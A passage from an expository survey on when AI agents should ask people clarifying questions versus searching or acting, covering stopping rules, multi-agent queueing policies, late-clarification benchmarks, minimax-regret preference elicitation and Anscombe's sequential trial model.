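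Under "search first", the unit delays completion whenever the search succeeds, which happens half the time, because the agent has used the period to search and must still do the work. If the search fails, the agent can do the work while it waits for the person. Under "ask first", the unit causes a delay only if the person is away and the search then succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time. If the person is there, the answer arrives while the agent is working.

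As a result, the probability that the person has to answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75. With these costs, the switch occurs when p is between 0.42 and 0.525. Below that range the agent should ask first even with no work left, and above it should search first even with one unit left.

The effect is more common when the agent can search repeatedly. Wang and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of availability, p and α. With repeated searches, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the combinations, compared with between 26% and 56% with a single search.

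### Withdrawing a question

Some interfaces treat a question as a handover, so the agent stops searching once it asks. The last column of the table gives the cost of asking in that case. Under this rule, an agent with one unit of work would search first, at a cost of 3.60. If it can keep searching after asking and withdraw its question, it should ask first, at a cost of 3.55.

Allowing withdrawal makes the person answer more often in this case, with probability 0.75 instead of 0.50, because the agent now asks at the start instead of only after a failed search. On average, faster completion saves 0.75 and fewer searches save 0.05, while submission fees rise by 0.50 and answer fees by 0.25, for a net saving of 0.05.

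That margin is small, since searching first would cost less again if the submission fee were above 1.1 instead of 1. Over the wider range of cases with repeated searches, withdrawal always lowered the total cost, by an average of 1.9% to 6.6% depending on α and the amount of work. It also raised the expected number of answers in 19% to 40% of cases.

So an agent that rarely interrupts people is not necessarily using their time well. But this conclusion depends on κ and η covering the full burden of an interruption, and Wang and colleagues chose both values for illustration.

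### Several agents and one person

When several agents share one person, answering one agent makes the others wait. The simplest way to decide who goes first is to score each task using only its own state and answer the agent whose task scores highest. The Gittins index from the previous section is such a score. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021) uses a related score, the Whittle index, to assign M human operators, one each, to the M robots with the highest scores.

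Wang and colleagues prove by example that no score of this kind is always optimal in their model. The example has three tasks with no independent work left. One search settles whether the records hold the answer, and the person is always available. Each search costs 0.01, and each answered question costs 0.10 in fees.

| Task | Cost per period of delay | Chance that the records hold the answer |
|---|---|---|
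| A | 4 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |

The next table gives the lowest expected total cost for each choice of whom to answer first.

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

Suppose only A and B are waiting, and the person answers A while B's agent searches. The first period costs 5 in delay, 0.10 in fees and 0.01 for the search, or 5.11 in total. B's search fails with probability 0.9, and B then needs an answer that costs 1.10 including delay, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10. If the person answers B while A's agent searches, the first period costs the same, but A's search fails with probability 0.25 and A then needs an answer that costs 4.10 including delay. That expected total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10 = 6.135, so the person should answer A first.

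C's answer isn't in any record, so C will need the person whatever happens. Adding it raises the first period's cost to 5.61. If the person answers A first, B and C will probably both still be waiting:

5.61 + 0.9 × 2.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 7.65.

If the person answers B first, A's own search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C:

5.61 + 0.25 × 5.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 7.36.

Now B should go first. A and B have not changed, so no score computed from each task alone can give the right order in both cases.

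Such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues drew 4,000 random sets of three tasks of this type and kept the 3,942 in which one of the first two tasks was clearly preferable to the other. Adding the third task reversed that preference in 2.0% of these sets and changed the best decision in 0.8%. A good score may therefore be adequate in practice, though it can't be optimal in general.

### A policy built from pairs of tasks

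Computing the exact best policy takes too long for more than a few tasks, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the *Pairwise Coordination Policy*, which requires exact solutions only for each single task and each pair of tasks.

Let Vᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task i if it had a person to itself, and Vᵢⱼ the lowest cost of tasks i and j if they shared one. The difference

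Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

is the cost of making the two tasks share. For example, take two tasks with no work left and no chance of a successful search, with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period. If the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so Δ is 2.

The policy estimates the future cost of a group of tasks by adding all the Vᵢ and all the Δᵢⱼ. In every period it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. The estimate is exact when at most two tasks are unanswered. In the example with A, B and C, at most two tasks are unanswered after the first answer, and the policy correctly starts with B.

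The pairwise policy also has a worst-case guarantee when no remaining search can succeed, so that every open question needs the person. Its cost is then at most twice the lowest possible. Leaving fees aside, every policy costs at least the minimum possible if only the work took time, and at least the minimum possible if only the queue did. The pairwise policy never costs more than the sum of these two minimums, which is at most twice the larger one. In 180 test cases of this kind, it was optimal in 175 and at most 6% above the optimum in the rest.

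The factor of two doesn't cover cases in which a search could still succeed. For those, Wang and colleagues give a bound that must be checked case by case, which takes about as much computation as solving the problem exactly. Whether a general guarantee exists is an open question.

Comparing questions in pairs can also miss a bottleneck. Suppose twelve identical tasks each have nine units of independent work. There are no fees, and the person who answers questions is always available. The person can answer any two questions before the work runs out, so every Δ is zero at first and asking now looks no better than asking later. A version of the policy that waits when there is a tie starts asking too late and has a cost of 163, compared with 114 for the best policy. Wang and colleagues therefore break ties in favour of answering a question, which is optimal here.

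They compared the policy with the exact optimum in 864 synthetic cases, which had three or four tasks each and varied in amount of work, availability and search costs.

| Policy | Average excess over the lowest possible cost | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Each task treated as if it had its own person | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
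| Finish the work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

The pairwise policy reduces costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with the three simple rules. The policy in the second row ignores the queue and is already close to optimal, so most of that gain comes from balancing searching against asking on each task. Coordination reduces costs by about another 1% on average. It matters more in larger groups. The pairwise policy's advantage over the second-row policy grows from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

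The second policy's main mistake is searching too little when searches are expensive. It includes only a successful search's value to the agent making it, although a success also frees the person to answer somebody else.

Wang and colleagues then had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver within a time limit the agent didn't know. A search returned six documents, such as drafts, outdated versions and limits for other purchases, and included the binding limit only if it succeeded. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, made all 640 supplier choices correctly. They also recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents without the limit.

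The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies in one of them. It made a clear difference only when the person was available a quarter of the time and each search cost 1.5. In that setting, its cost was on average 11.2% lower than that of the policy that treats each task separately, with a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points across only ten groups of tasks. The pairwise policy averaged 3.6 searches and 3.0 questions per group, while the separate-task policy asked all four questions and never searched.

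This study is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the policies determined when to search and ask, and the agents only carried out the steps. Random draws from the model determined which searches succeeded and when the scripted person was available. The study therefore shows that agents can follow such a policy, but it doesn't test whether real records and managers behave as the model assumes.

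### What happens when the answer comes late

In the model, the agent works only on parts of the task that don't depend on the missing information. Real agents often guess and carry on. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an answer is still worth after an agent has worked from a guess. In one example, an agent builds a table for 30 steps before it learns that "quarterly" meant fiscal quarters.

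The study used 84 task variants, each with some essential information removed. Of these, 36 were short tool-use tasks from the MCP-Atlas benchmark, 30 were office tasks from TheAgentCompany, which simulates a workplace, and 18 were software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all of them, while DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas.

The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, a message from the "user" supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the same model needed with full instructions. For comparison, each model also did every task with full instructions from the start and with the information missing throughout. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

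| Tasks and missing information | Full instructions | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
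| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

"Goal" means what the user wants produced, "input" means where the data are, and "constraint" means a rule or limit the result must satisfy. There were too few cases of a fourth kind, background knowledge, to draw firm conclusions.

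The first row shows the clearest effect. On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the steps was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% about three quarters of the benefit was gone. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually. On the software repairs, late information of all three kinds in the table still helped a good deal. Some repairs took a single step with full instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same time, which makes the values in those rows more alike. The office tasks were so hard that timing made little visible difference.

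Gulati and colleagues' figures don't support the claim in their summary that any clarification after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, information about goals, inputs and constraints that arrived after 90% of the steps still raised success by 12 to 25 points. On MCP-Atlas, late information about inputs was associated with lower success (0.25 compared with 0.33), but that result covers only 28 combinations of model and task. Gulati and colleagues also report elsewhere in the paper that the benefit declines without a sharp cut-off.

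They also ran 300 sessions on office tasks in which three of the models could decide whether and when to ask questions. A prompt warned the models that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues consider 43% or halfway far too late for questions about goals. That judgement relies on the other benchmarks, because even early information about the goal brought no measurable benefit on the office tasks.

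### How the findings fit the stopping model

Both lines of work favour early questions, but for different reasons. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the agent asks early because the person may be away and because the answer can arrive while it works. An answer is as good during the independent work as at the start, but once that work is finished, each further period of waiting carries a penalty of w. The model therefore predicts that the benefit stays level at first and then declines, whereas in the goal results on MCP-Atlas it falls most steeply at the beginning.

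The difference is due to work that depends on a guess. Gulati and colleagues describe it with a bound. If C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information, the value of an answer at time t is at most

(value at the start) × (1 − C(t)).

The bound assumes the agent can't undo those actions. A goal affects almost every later step, so C(t) rises quickly. In Wang and colleagues' model, C(t) is always zero.

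Gulati and colleagues estimated wasted effort by counting the actions that agents took before the message but not in the runs with full instructions. On the office tasks, the share of such actions rose from zero when the message came after 10% of the steps to 21.7% when it came after 90%. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits on the waste, because some of the extra actions were exploration that helped the agent.

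The results for different kinds of information fit the stopping model better. By exploring, an agent can often find the right data source, which corresponds to a high p, but it can rarely learn what the user wants. When p is zero, an agent with no other work should ask immediately, whatever the submission fee, because it will have to pay the fee eventually. So the model also implies that an agent should ask about goals first and search for inputs. The comparison is loose because messages in the experiment were free and no agent had to choose between searching and asking.

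A long task may need several conversations with the user. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, study when to schedule a fixed number of reviews and find that the gaps between them should never get shorter, so reviews are most frequent early on. In their model, the agent's error depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review. Putting the shorter gaps first therefore leaves the total error unchanged but moves reviews earlier, when the person has less to read. The result depends on later reviews taking more work and doesn't require early mistakes to do more damage than later ones.

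Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent never acts on a guess, and they suggest letting it do so at the risk of having to redo the work. They also assume that every answer and every successful search is correct. The purchasing study couldn't test this assumption, because exactly one document in each successful search was binding and the agents never misread it. If a record could be out of date, finding it would be evidence rather than proof, as with the old files, and the agent would again need to decide how confident it must be before it stops.

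The person's availability is also simpler than in real life, because it is independent from one period to the next. Real people tend to check in, answer several questions and leave, so an agent would have a reason to prepare its questions before the next visit.

The policy requires values for p, α and a. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of errors in these values, using 144 of their cases with four tasks. The pairwise policy's average excess cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but its largest excess rose from 1.76% to 10.26%. The worst results came from underestimating the person's availability by 0.2. With that error, the policy that ignored the queue did better, with an average excess of 0.53%, because its tendency to ask too often offset the error. When the estimate of p was half the true value, the policy that ignored the queue had an average excess of 4.02%, compared with 0.64%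 for the pairwise policy.

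## Regret on a single task

The stopping rules so far all need probabilities, such as the 0.85 for the fiscal reading or the chance that the records hold an answer, and errors in these probabilities can lead to large losses. An agent without reliable probabilities can still list the possible readings and work out how much each plan could lose under each one. *Minimax regret* uses only these losses to choose a plan and to decide when to stop asking.

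### From one rival plan to the worst case

Let Θ be the set of readings that the agent has not yet ruled out. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define the criterion in three steps. *Pairwise regret* is the most that plan a could lose against one particular rival a′:

R(a, a′, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of [U(a′, θ) − U(a, θ)].

*Maximum regret* is the pairwise regret of a against its strongest rival:

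MR(a, Θ) = max over a′ of R(a, a′, Θ).

Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any plan can achieve:

MMR(Θ) = min over a of MR(a, Θ).

For this section only, the agent with the manager's report has a third plan, preparing both versions. This plan is worth 7 under either reading, because the manager gets the right report but has to work out which one it is.

| Plan | Regret if fiscal | Regret if calendar | Maximum regret | Expected regret at a belief of 0.85 |
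|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the fiscal version | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Prepare the calendar version | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Prepare both versions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An agent that minimises maximum regret prepares both versions, since its regret is then at most 3. An agent that maximises expected payoff prepares the fiscal version, which is worth 8.5 on average, compared with 7 for preparing both.

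Any probability of "fiscal" above 0.7 leads to choosing the fiscal version. The choice to prepare both versions doesn't depend on that probability, but it does depend on the payoffs and on having a complete list of readings. If "quarterly" could also mean a third convention, under which both versions are useless and a correct version is worth 10, the maximum regret of preparing both would rise from 3 to 10.

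A more familiar cautious rule, *maximin*, selects the plan with the highest worst-case payoff. It also leads to preparing both versions here, but the two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose one plan has a payoff of either 10 or 0 and another always has a payoff of 1. Maximin selects the safe plan, but minimax regret selects the risky one because it can fall short by at most 1, while the safe plan can fall short by 9.

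### Asking until the bound is small enough

The same calculation can tell the agent when to stop asking:

1. Compute the minimax regret and the plan that achieves it.
2. If the minimax regret is no higher than a chosen tolerance, carry out that plan.
3. Otherwise make a query, remove the readings that the answer rules out, and return to step 1.

Removing readings can never raise minimax regret. When the loop ends, the agent's plan falls short of the best plan by no more than the tolerance, whichever remaining reading is true. In the report example, a truthful answer from the manager leaves one reading and reduces minimax regret from 3 to 0. If the tolerance is 3 or more, the agent asks nothing and prepares both versions.

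The query cost c is a natural tolerance for the loop, although it doesn't appear in the loop itself. Under any belief over the remaining readings, the value of perfect information equals the lowest expected regret of any plan. The expected regret of the minimax-regret plan can't exceed its largest regret, so the value of perfect information is never higher than the minimax regret. Once the minimax regret is below c, no belief over those readings would justify another query.

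The loop can still ask more often than an agent maximising expected payoff would. Suppose asking the manager reduces the payoff by 2. An agent that wants to limit its worst-case loss should ask, because it would otherwise risk losing 3. But at a belief of 0.85, perfect information would raise the expected payoff by only 1.5, so an agent that maximises expected payoff should not ask.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested the loop on simulated car-rental customers. The cars had 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations, and a customer's preferences had 378 unknown parameters. The questions included "local" ones, which vary a few attributes and hold the others fixed, and "global" ones about complete cars, which are harder for people to answer. Most strategies for choosing questions reduced minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, but only those with global questions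 brought it to zero. A system with a tolerance of 0.05 could therefore omit the global questions.

### Learning rewards for a Markov decision process

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a standard model of a task with many steps. At each step the task is in one of several states and the agent takes an action. The state and the action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* specifies an action for every state, and its value is the expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. Here the plans are policies and the readings are possible reward functions.

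*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) studies an agent that knows how its actions change the state but not what the user would reward. Users find rewards hard to specify because each combination of state and action needs its own number. They may also confuse a state's immediate reward with the value of the better states it leads to.

The agent starts with a lower and an upper bound for each reward. It then asks questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", where b is the midpoint between that reward's bounds, so each answer halves the interval between them.

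Let f(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The value of the policy is then the sum of r(s, a) f(s, a) over all states and actions, or r·f for short. If 𝓡 is the set of reward functions still possible and g is a rival policy, the minimax regret is

MMR(𝓡) = min over f of max over r in 𝓡 and g of [r·g − r·f].

Regan and Boutilier compute this as a game against an adversary. They first find the policy that does best against a short list of pairs, each containing a reward function and a rival policy. They then search all of 𝓡 for the reward function and rival that give this policy its largest regret. If that regret is larger than the policy's largest regret on the list, they add the new pair and repeat. Otherwise, they return the current policy.

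They tried two strategies for choosing the next question. *Halve largest gap* selects the reward with the widest interval. *Current solution* multiplies the width of each interval by how often the current policy, or the adversary's policy, uses that state and action, and selects the largest product. Suppose one reward has an interval of width 8 but neither policy earns it, while another has an interval of width 2 and one of the policies earns it five times. Halve largest gap selects the first reward, although the answer can't reduce the current regret, while current solution selects the second.

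The main test used 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and five actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered queries from a hidden reward function. With the current-solution strategy, the agent found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 queries on average. The agent needed more queries, though fewer than 100, to reduce minimax regret to zero and so prove that its policy was optimal.

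Proving that a policy is close to the best takes longer than finding one, because the agent can't observe its true regret. Regan and Boutilier could measure it because they knew the hidden rewards, but the agent can compute only the worst case over every reward function that the answers to its queries haven't ruled out. Its policy may already be close to the best even though another policy would be much better under one of the remaining reward functions. Further queries then tighten the bound on regret more than they improve the policy.

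At the end, the agent was still uncertain about most of the rewards. The current solution method left the intervals at 67.8% of their original total length. The halve largest gap method reduced them to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly. Similarly, the first old file reduced the agent's uncertainty without improving its report. The current solution method even outperformed the maximin methods on the maximin measure, except at the very start.

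In a second test, the agent had to allocate computing resources between two servers. Each query required a heavy calculation to find the value of a given allocation to a server. There were 900 rewards, but regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries, and the agent asked about only 12% of the rewards. A version that used maximin with the same query strategy asked about 68%.

Exact minimax regret takes too long to compute for large MDPs, so the server test used an approximation. Its average error was below 10% on the random MDPs, but it never overestimates minimax regret and sometimes underestimates it, so a system that relies on it may stop asking before minimax regret has fallen to the system's tolerance.

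### Implausible worst cases

Minimax regret can make an agent give up a lot of expected payoff to guard against a reading that is almost certainly false. Preparing both versions lowers the expected payoff by 1.5 when the agent's belief in the more likely reading is 0.85, and by 2.9 when it is 0.99. The agent may also use many of its questions to rule out reward functions that no real user has.

Regan and Boutilier point out that methods based on a prior give no worst-case guarantee and are often harder to compute. This is a good reply when the agent has no basis for its probabilities. For the report, which side is right depends on whether the agent can be confident that "fiscal" has a probability above 0.7. If it can, it can combine regret with probabilities in several ways.

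The simplest approach is to drop the least likely readings before looking for the worst case. The result depends on the limit the agent sets on the combined probability of the dropped readings. With a limit of 0.2, only "fiscal" remains and minimax regret is zero. With a limit of 0.1, "calendar" also remains and the agent prepares both versions.

Another way is to average over the belief. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) does this for a robot that learns to set a table from demonstrations. If the demonstrators always put the dishes down before the cutlery, this could be a rule or a coincidence, so the robot holds a belief over several possible rules. Each rule is a formula in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions on events over time, such as "never place the fork" or "don't place the bowl until the plate is down".

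Shah and colleagues compare four criteria for choosing a run α, meaning a complete sequence of actions. The robot can satisfy the most likely formula, or satisfy as many formulas as possible. Under the criterion that they call "minimum regret", it maximises

Σ P(φ) s(α, φ),

where s is 1 if the run satisfies formula φ and −1 if it doesn't. The "chance constrained" criterion uses the same sum but keeps only the most likely formulas, dropping others with a total probability of at most δ.

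The minimum-regret criterion maximises expected payoff, which is the same as minimising expected regret, so it isn't a worst-case rule despite its name. In one of the paper's examples, three formulas have probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, and a run can satisfy either the first two or the third. Satisfying the third scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the robot ignores the other two. A worst-case rule would rank the two runs equally, because each violates a formula that the other satisfies.

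In the dinner-table task, the robot could place the eight objects in 6,720 correct orders. Its belief covered 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most likely. The results table shows 20,000 simulated runs for each criterion.

| Criterion | Formulas considered | Runs that broke the true rule | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
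| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The robot that acted only on the most likely formula failed about half the time, because that formula lacked one of the true ordering rules. Considering three formulas was enough to avoid almost all of these failures, even though the true formula wasn't among them. The minimum-regret robot was the safest, but it used the fewest orderings because it also obeyed rules that nobody had intended.

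In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot asks about such rules by performing a run that the teacher accepts or rejects. It chooses the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 0.5. In a simple case, the robot must place the bowl and leave out the fork, and there is a 0.3 probability that the plate must go down before the bowl. Placing the plate and then the bowl is acceptable either way, so the robot already has a plan with no regret. It still asks by placing the bowl alone, which is acceptable with probability 0.7.

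Strictly, this question has zero value of information, because the current plan would remain best after either answer. The robot could gain flexibility by learning that it may leave out the plate, but the payoffs don't include that benefit.

In a study with 27 participants, the robot saw two demonstrations and then asked three questions, with no rule for stopping earlier. The robot again planned well without fully knowing the task. It set the table correctly in every test run, although its most likely formula matched the intended one for only 16 participants.

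Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, still look for large losses but discount the unlikely ones. Their robot shows a user two paths, P and Q, and asks which is better. The user judges a path by a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars, and the robot doesn't know the weights. Each path is the best one for some possible set of weights, w_P or w_Q. The regret of P if w_Q is correct is a ratio, the cost of P divided by the lowest possible cost. A path with a cost of 12 when the best has a cost of 10 therefore has a regret of 1.2. The robot shows the pair with the highest value of

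P(w_P) P(w_Q) [r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P)],

where the probabilities reflect the answers so far and r(w_P, w_Q) is the regret of P under w_Q.

Wilde and colleagues compared this regret method with one that chooses questions to maximise information gain about the weights. In a simple driving task the two methods did about equally well. When the task had more features, the regret method had almost no error after eight questions, while the information-gain method still had a median error of about 0.05 after ten. In a third task, a mobile robot had to learn which of 18 areas to avoid or prefer. The regret method found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions. Many weights lead to the same path, so learning more about the weights often doesn't help the robot.

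The regret questions were also easier in the driving tasks, because two paths with high regret differ clearly. In the simple task, simulated users had a 94% chance of choosing correctly on average, compared with 84% for the information-gain questions. Wilde and colleagues didn't test the method with people. Their robot always asks a fixed number of questions, and it couldn't decide when to stop by comparing their ratio with a query cost, because the ratio has no units.

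### Answers that may be wrong

The basic loop removes a reading only when an answer rules it out, and an old file never rules one out. Even after ten files with fiscal quarters, both readings remain possible and minimax regret is still 3. Treating each file as proof would be worse, because a single "calendar" file would eliminate the fiscal reading and bring minimax regret to zero, even though that reading would still have a probability of 0.59 by Bayes' rule.

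Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, deal with them by replacing the set of possible readings with a probability distribution. In the notation used here, their pairwise expected regret is

Σ b(θ) max{0, U(a′, θ) − U(a, θ)}.

As before, the minimax expected regret is found by taking the largest value over rivals a′ for each plan a, and then the smallest of these over all plans. The system asks the user to compare the resulting plan with its strongest rival, updates the belief by Bayes' rule, and repeats. It can stop once the minimax expected regret falls below a threshold, such as a set percentage of its initial value.

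This quantity differs from the expected regret of the first section because it compares the plan with one fixed rival instead of the best plan for each reading. Suppose the agent with the report is undecided. Preparing both versions loses 3 to the fiscal version half the time and 3 to the calendar version the other half. The average loss against either rival alone is 1.5, but the expected regret is 3. With a threshold of 2, the agent would stop asking even though perfect information is still worth 3. The method can also favour a different plan. At a belief of 0.75 in the fiscal reading, it favours preparing both versions, with an average loss of 2.25 against 2.5 for the fiscal version, although the fiscal version has the higher expected payoff.

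Bourdache and colleagues tested their method on 50 random problems in which a user with five objectives selects from 100 items under a weight limit. Even when 24% of the answers were wrong, the method's final recommendations averaged at least 96% of the best possible value. From the sixth question on, three quarters of the recommendations reached at least 95%. A worst-case method that assumed every answer was correct needed fewer questions, but none of its recommendations exceeded 94%, and three quarters were at or below 90%.

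The comparison favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because the simulated errors followed the kind of noise it assumes. The simulated users were also extreme, since each cared about only one of the five objectives. Still, the comparison shows that a worst-case guarantee means little if the answers it relies on are wrong.

An agent can also plan for the worst case but rule out unlikely errors in the user's answers. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) allow answers to be inconsistent only within set bounds. They then look for the recommendation with the smallest worst-case regret or the highest worst-case utility, and find that the best questions depend on which of the two they use. They apply the method to choosing a housing policy for people experiencing homelessness.

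For the old files, a similar limit might be that at most one file is misleading. Two "calendar" files would then rule out the fiscal reading. But if each file independently has a 20% chance of being misleading, two files will both be misleading 4% of the time, and the guarantee will be false in those cases.

### When the options change

A bound on regret applies only to the plans that the agent compared. Suppose the agent accepts a tolerance of 3 and decides to prepare both versions without asking anything. If the deadline is moved earlier, leaving time for only one version, minimax regret rises to 10, although the agent knows as much about the task as before. This risk grows as the questions become more specific to the current decision. Regan and Boutilier's agent needed few questions because it ignored most rewards, and those rewards could matter in another environment.

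Wilde and colleagues tested whether a low error in one situation predicts a low error in others. The correlation was 0.92 in the driving task and 0.80 with more features. For the mobile robot there was no correlation, because learning about the areas near one route reveals little about the areas near another.

The risk is serious for policies that allocate donor hearts, because the feasible policies may change with the patients, the supply of organs and clinical practice. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims to learn preferences that apply to any set of policies. Participants compare overall outcomes, such as survival after transplants and deaths on the waiting list, rather than choosing which of two patients should receive a heart. These outcomes can include ones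 that no current policy could produce.

One approach is to assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the outcomes and try to learn the weights accurately. If the learned weights are within a distance ε of the true ones, the estimated utility of any outcome profile of length 1 is wrong by at most ε. The profile with the highest estimated utility in any set of such profiles is then at most 2ε worse than the true best in that set. A small regret bound for one set of policies doesn't guarantee small regret on another.

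This accuracy took about 40 questions per participant. An agent making a single decision may need far fewer questions, because it can ignore any weight that wouldn't change its choice. Most of the formal guarantees assume error-free answers. To allow for errors, Zilberstein and colleagues assume that a person prefers the worse of two profiles only if the profiles' utilities differ by at most a fixed margin.

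They then used the participants' combined weights to optimise an allocation policy, which achieved 95% of the utility of the best policy in hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Utility was calculated from the same learned weights, so these figures show that the optimisation works but not whether the weights are right.

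## Bayesian regret over many tasks

An agent with a series of similar tasks can use the answer to a query more than once. Its *Bayesian regret*, written BR(T), is its total regret over T tasks, averaged over the prior and the random outcomes it observes. The agent should minimise BR(T) plus its expected total query cost.

Suppose the manager can settle the question of quarters with certainty, but only in a meeting that costs 6. The answer is worth 1.5 per report, so the meeting isn't worthwhile for one report, but it is for five reports that follow the same convention, where the answer is worth 7.5 in total. The agent should ask before the first report, because the answer can't improve a report the agent has already delivered.

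This calculation assumes that the manager never comments on the reports. If a wrong report draws a complaint one time in five, an agent that never asks can deliver fiscal versions until it hears one. Its expected regret is then

1.5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ᵀ⁻¹),

which stays below 7.5 however long the series is. The meeting is now worth its cost only if there are at least eight reports. If one wrong report in four drew a complaint, the meeting would never be worth 6.

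An agent should also read more old files when the series is longer. With five reports due together, an agent that loses 0.5 per file should search as if it had one report and lost 0.1 per file, which doubles the average number of files it opens.

### Anscombe's clinical trial

In a 1963 review of a book on medical trials, the statistician Francis Anscombe described a simple stopping problem in which the agent learns by doing the task. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) restates and extends it.

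Each of N patients will get treatment A or treatment B. Doctors treat the first patients in pairs, one with each treatment, and see the results immediately. After any pair, they can end the trial and give all remaining patients the treatment that looks better. Responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and a mean of m + μ under A and m − μ under B. The doctors know σ but not μ.

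The better treatment beats the other by 2|μ|. In a trial with n patients, half get the worse treatment, for a total regret of n|μ|. If the doctors then choose wrongly, each remaining patient loses 2|μ|. For a trial of fixed size, the expected regret given μ is therefore

n|μ| + 2(N − n)|μ| × P(wrong choice).

There is no separate penalty for a query. The doctors learn by accepting worse results for some trial patients, just as an agent might learn by trying two report layouts on its first readers, some of whom get the worse one.

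Suppose the doctors must fix n in advance, and their prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ/10. Minimising expected regret then means maximising

(N − n) √[n / (n + 100)].

The first factor is the number of patients who can benefit from the choice, and the second rises towards 1 as the choice becomes more reliable. The last column of the table compares the expected gain with the gain doctors would achieve if they knew which treatment was better. Both gains are measured relative to assigning treatments at random.

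| Patients | Best trial size | Share of patients in the trial | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 160 | 16% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 636 | 6.4% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 2,162 | 2.2% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 6,996 | 0.7% | 99% |

As the number of patients N grows, the doctors should run a larger trial that includes a smaller share of them. For large N, the best trial size grows with the square root of N. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard and colleagues, 2017) shows that the same rate holds for a much wider range of response distributions and payoffs.

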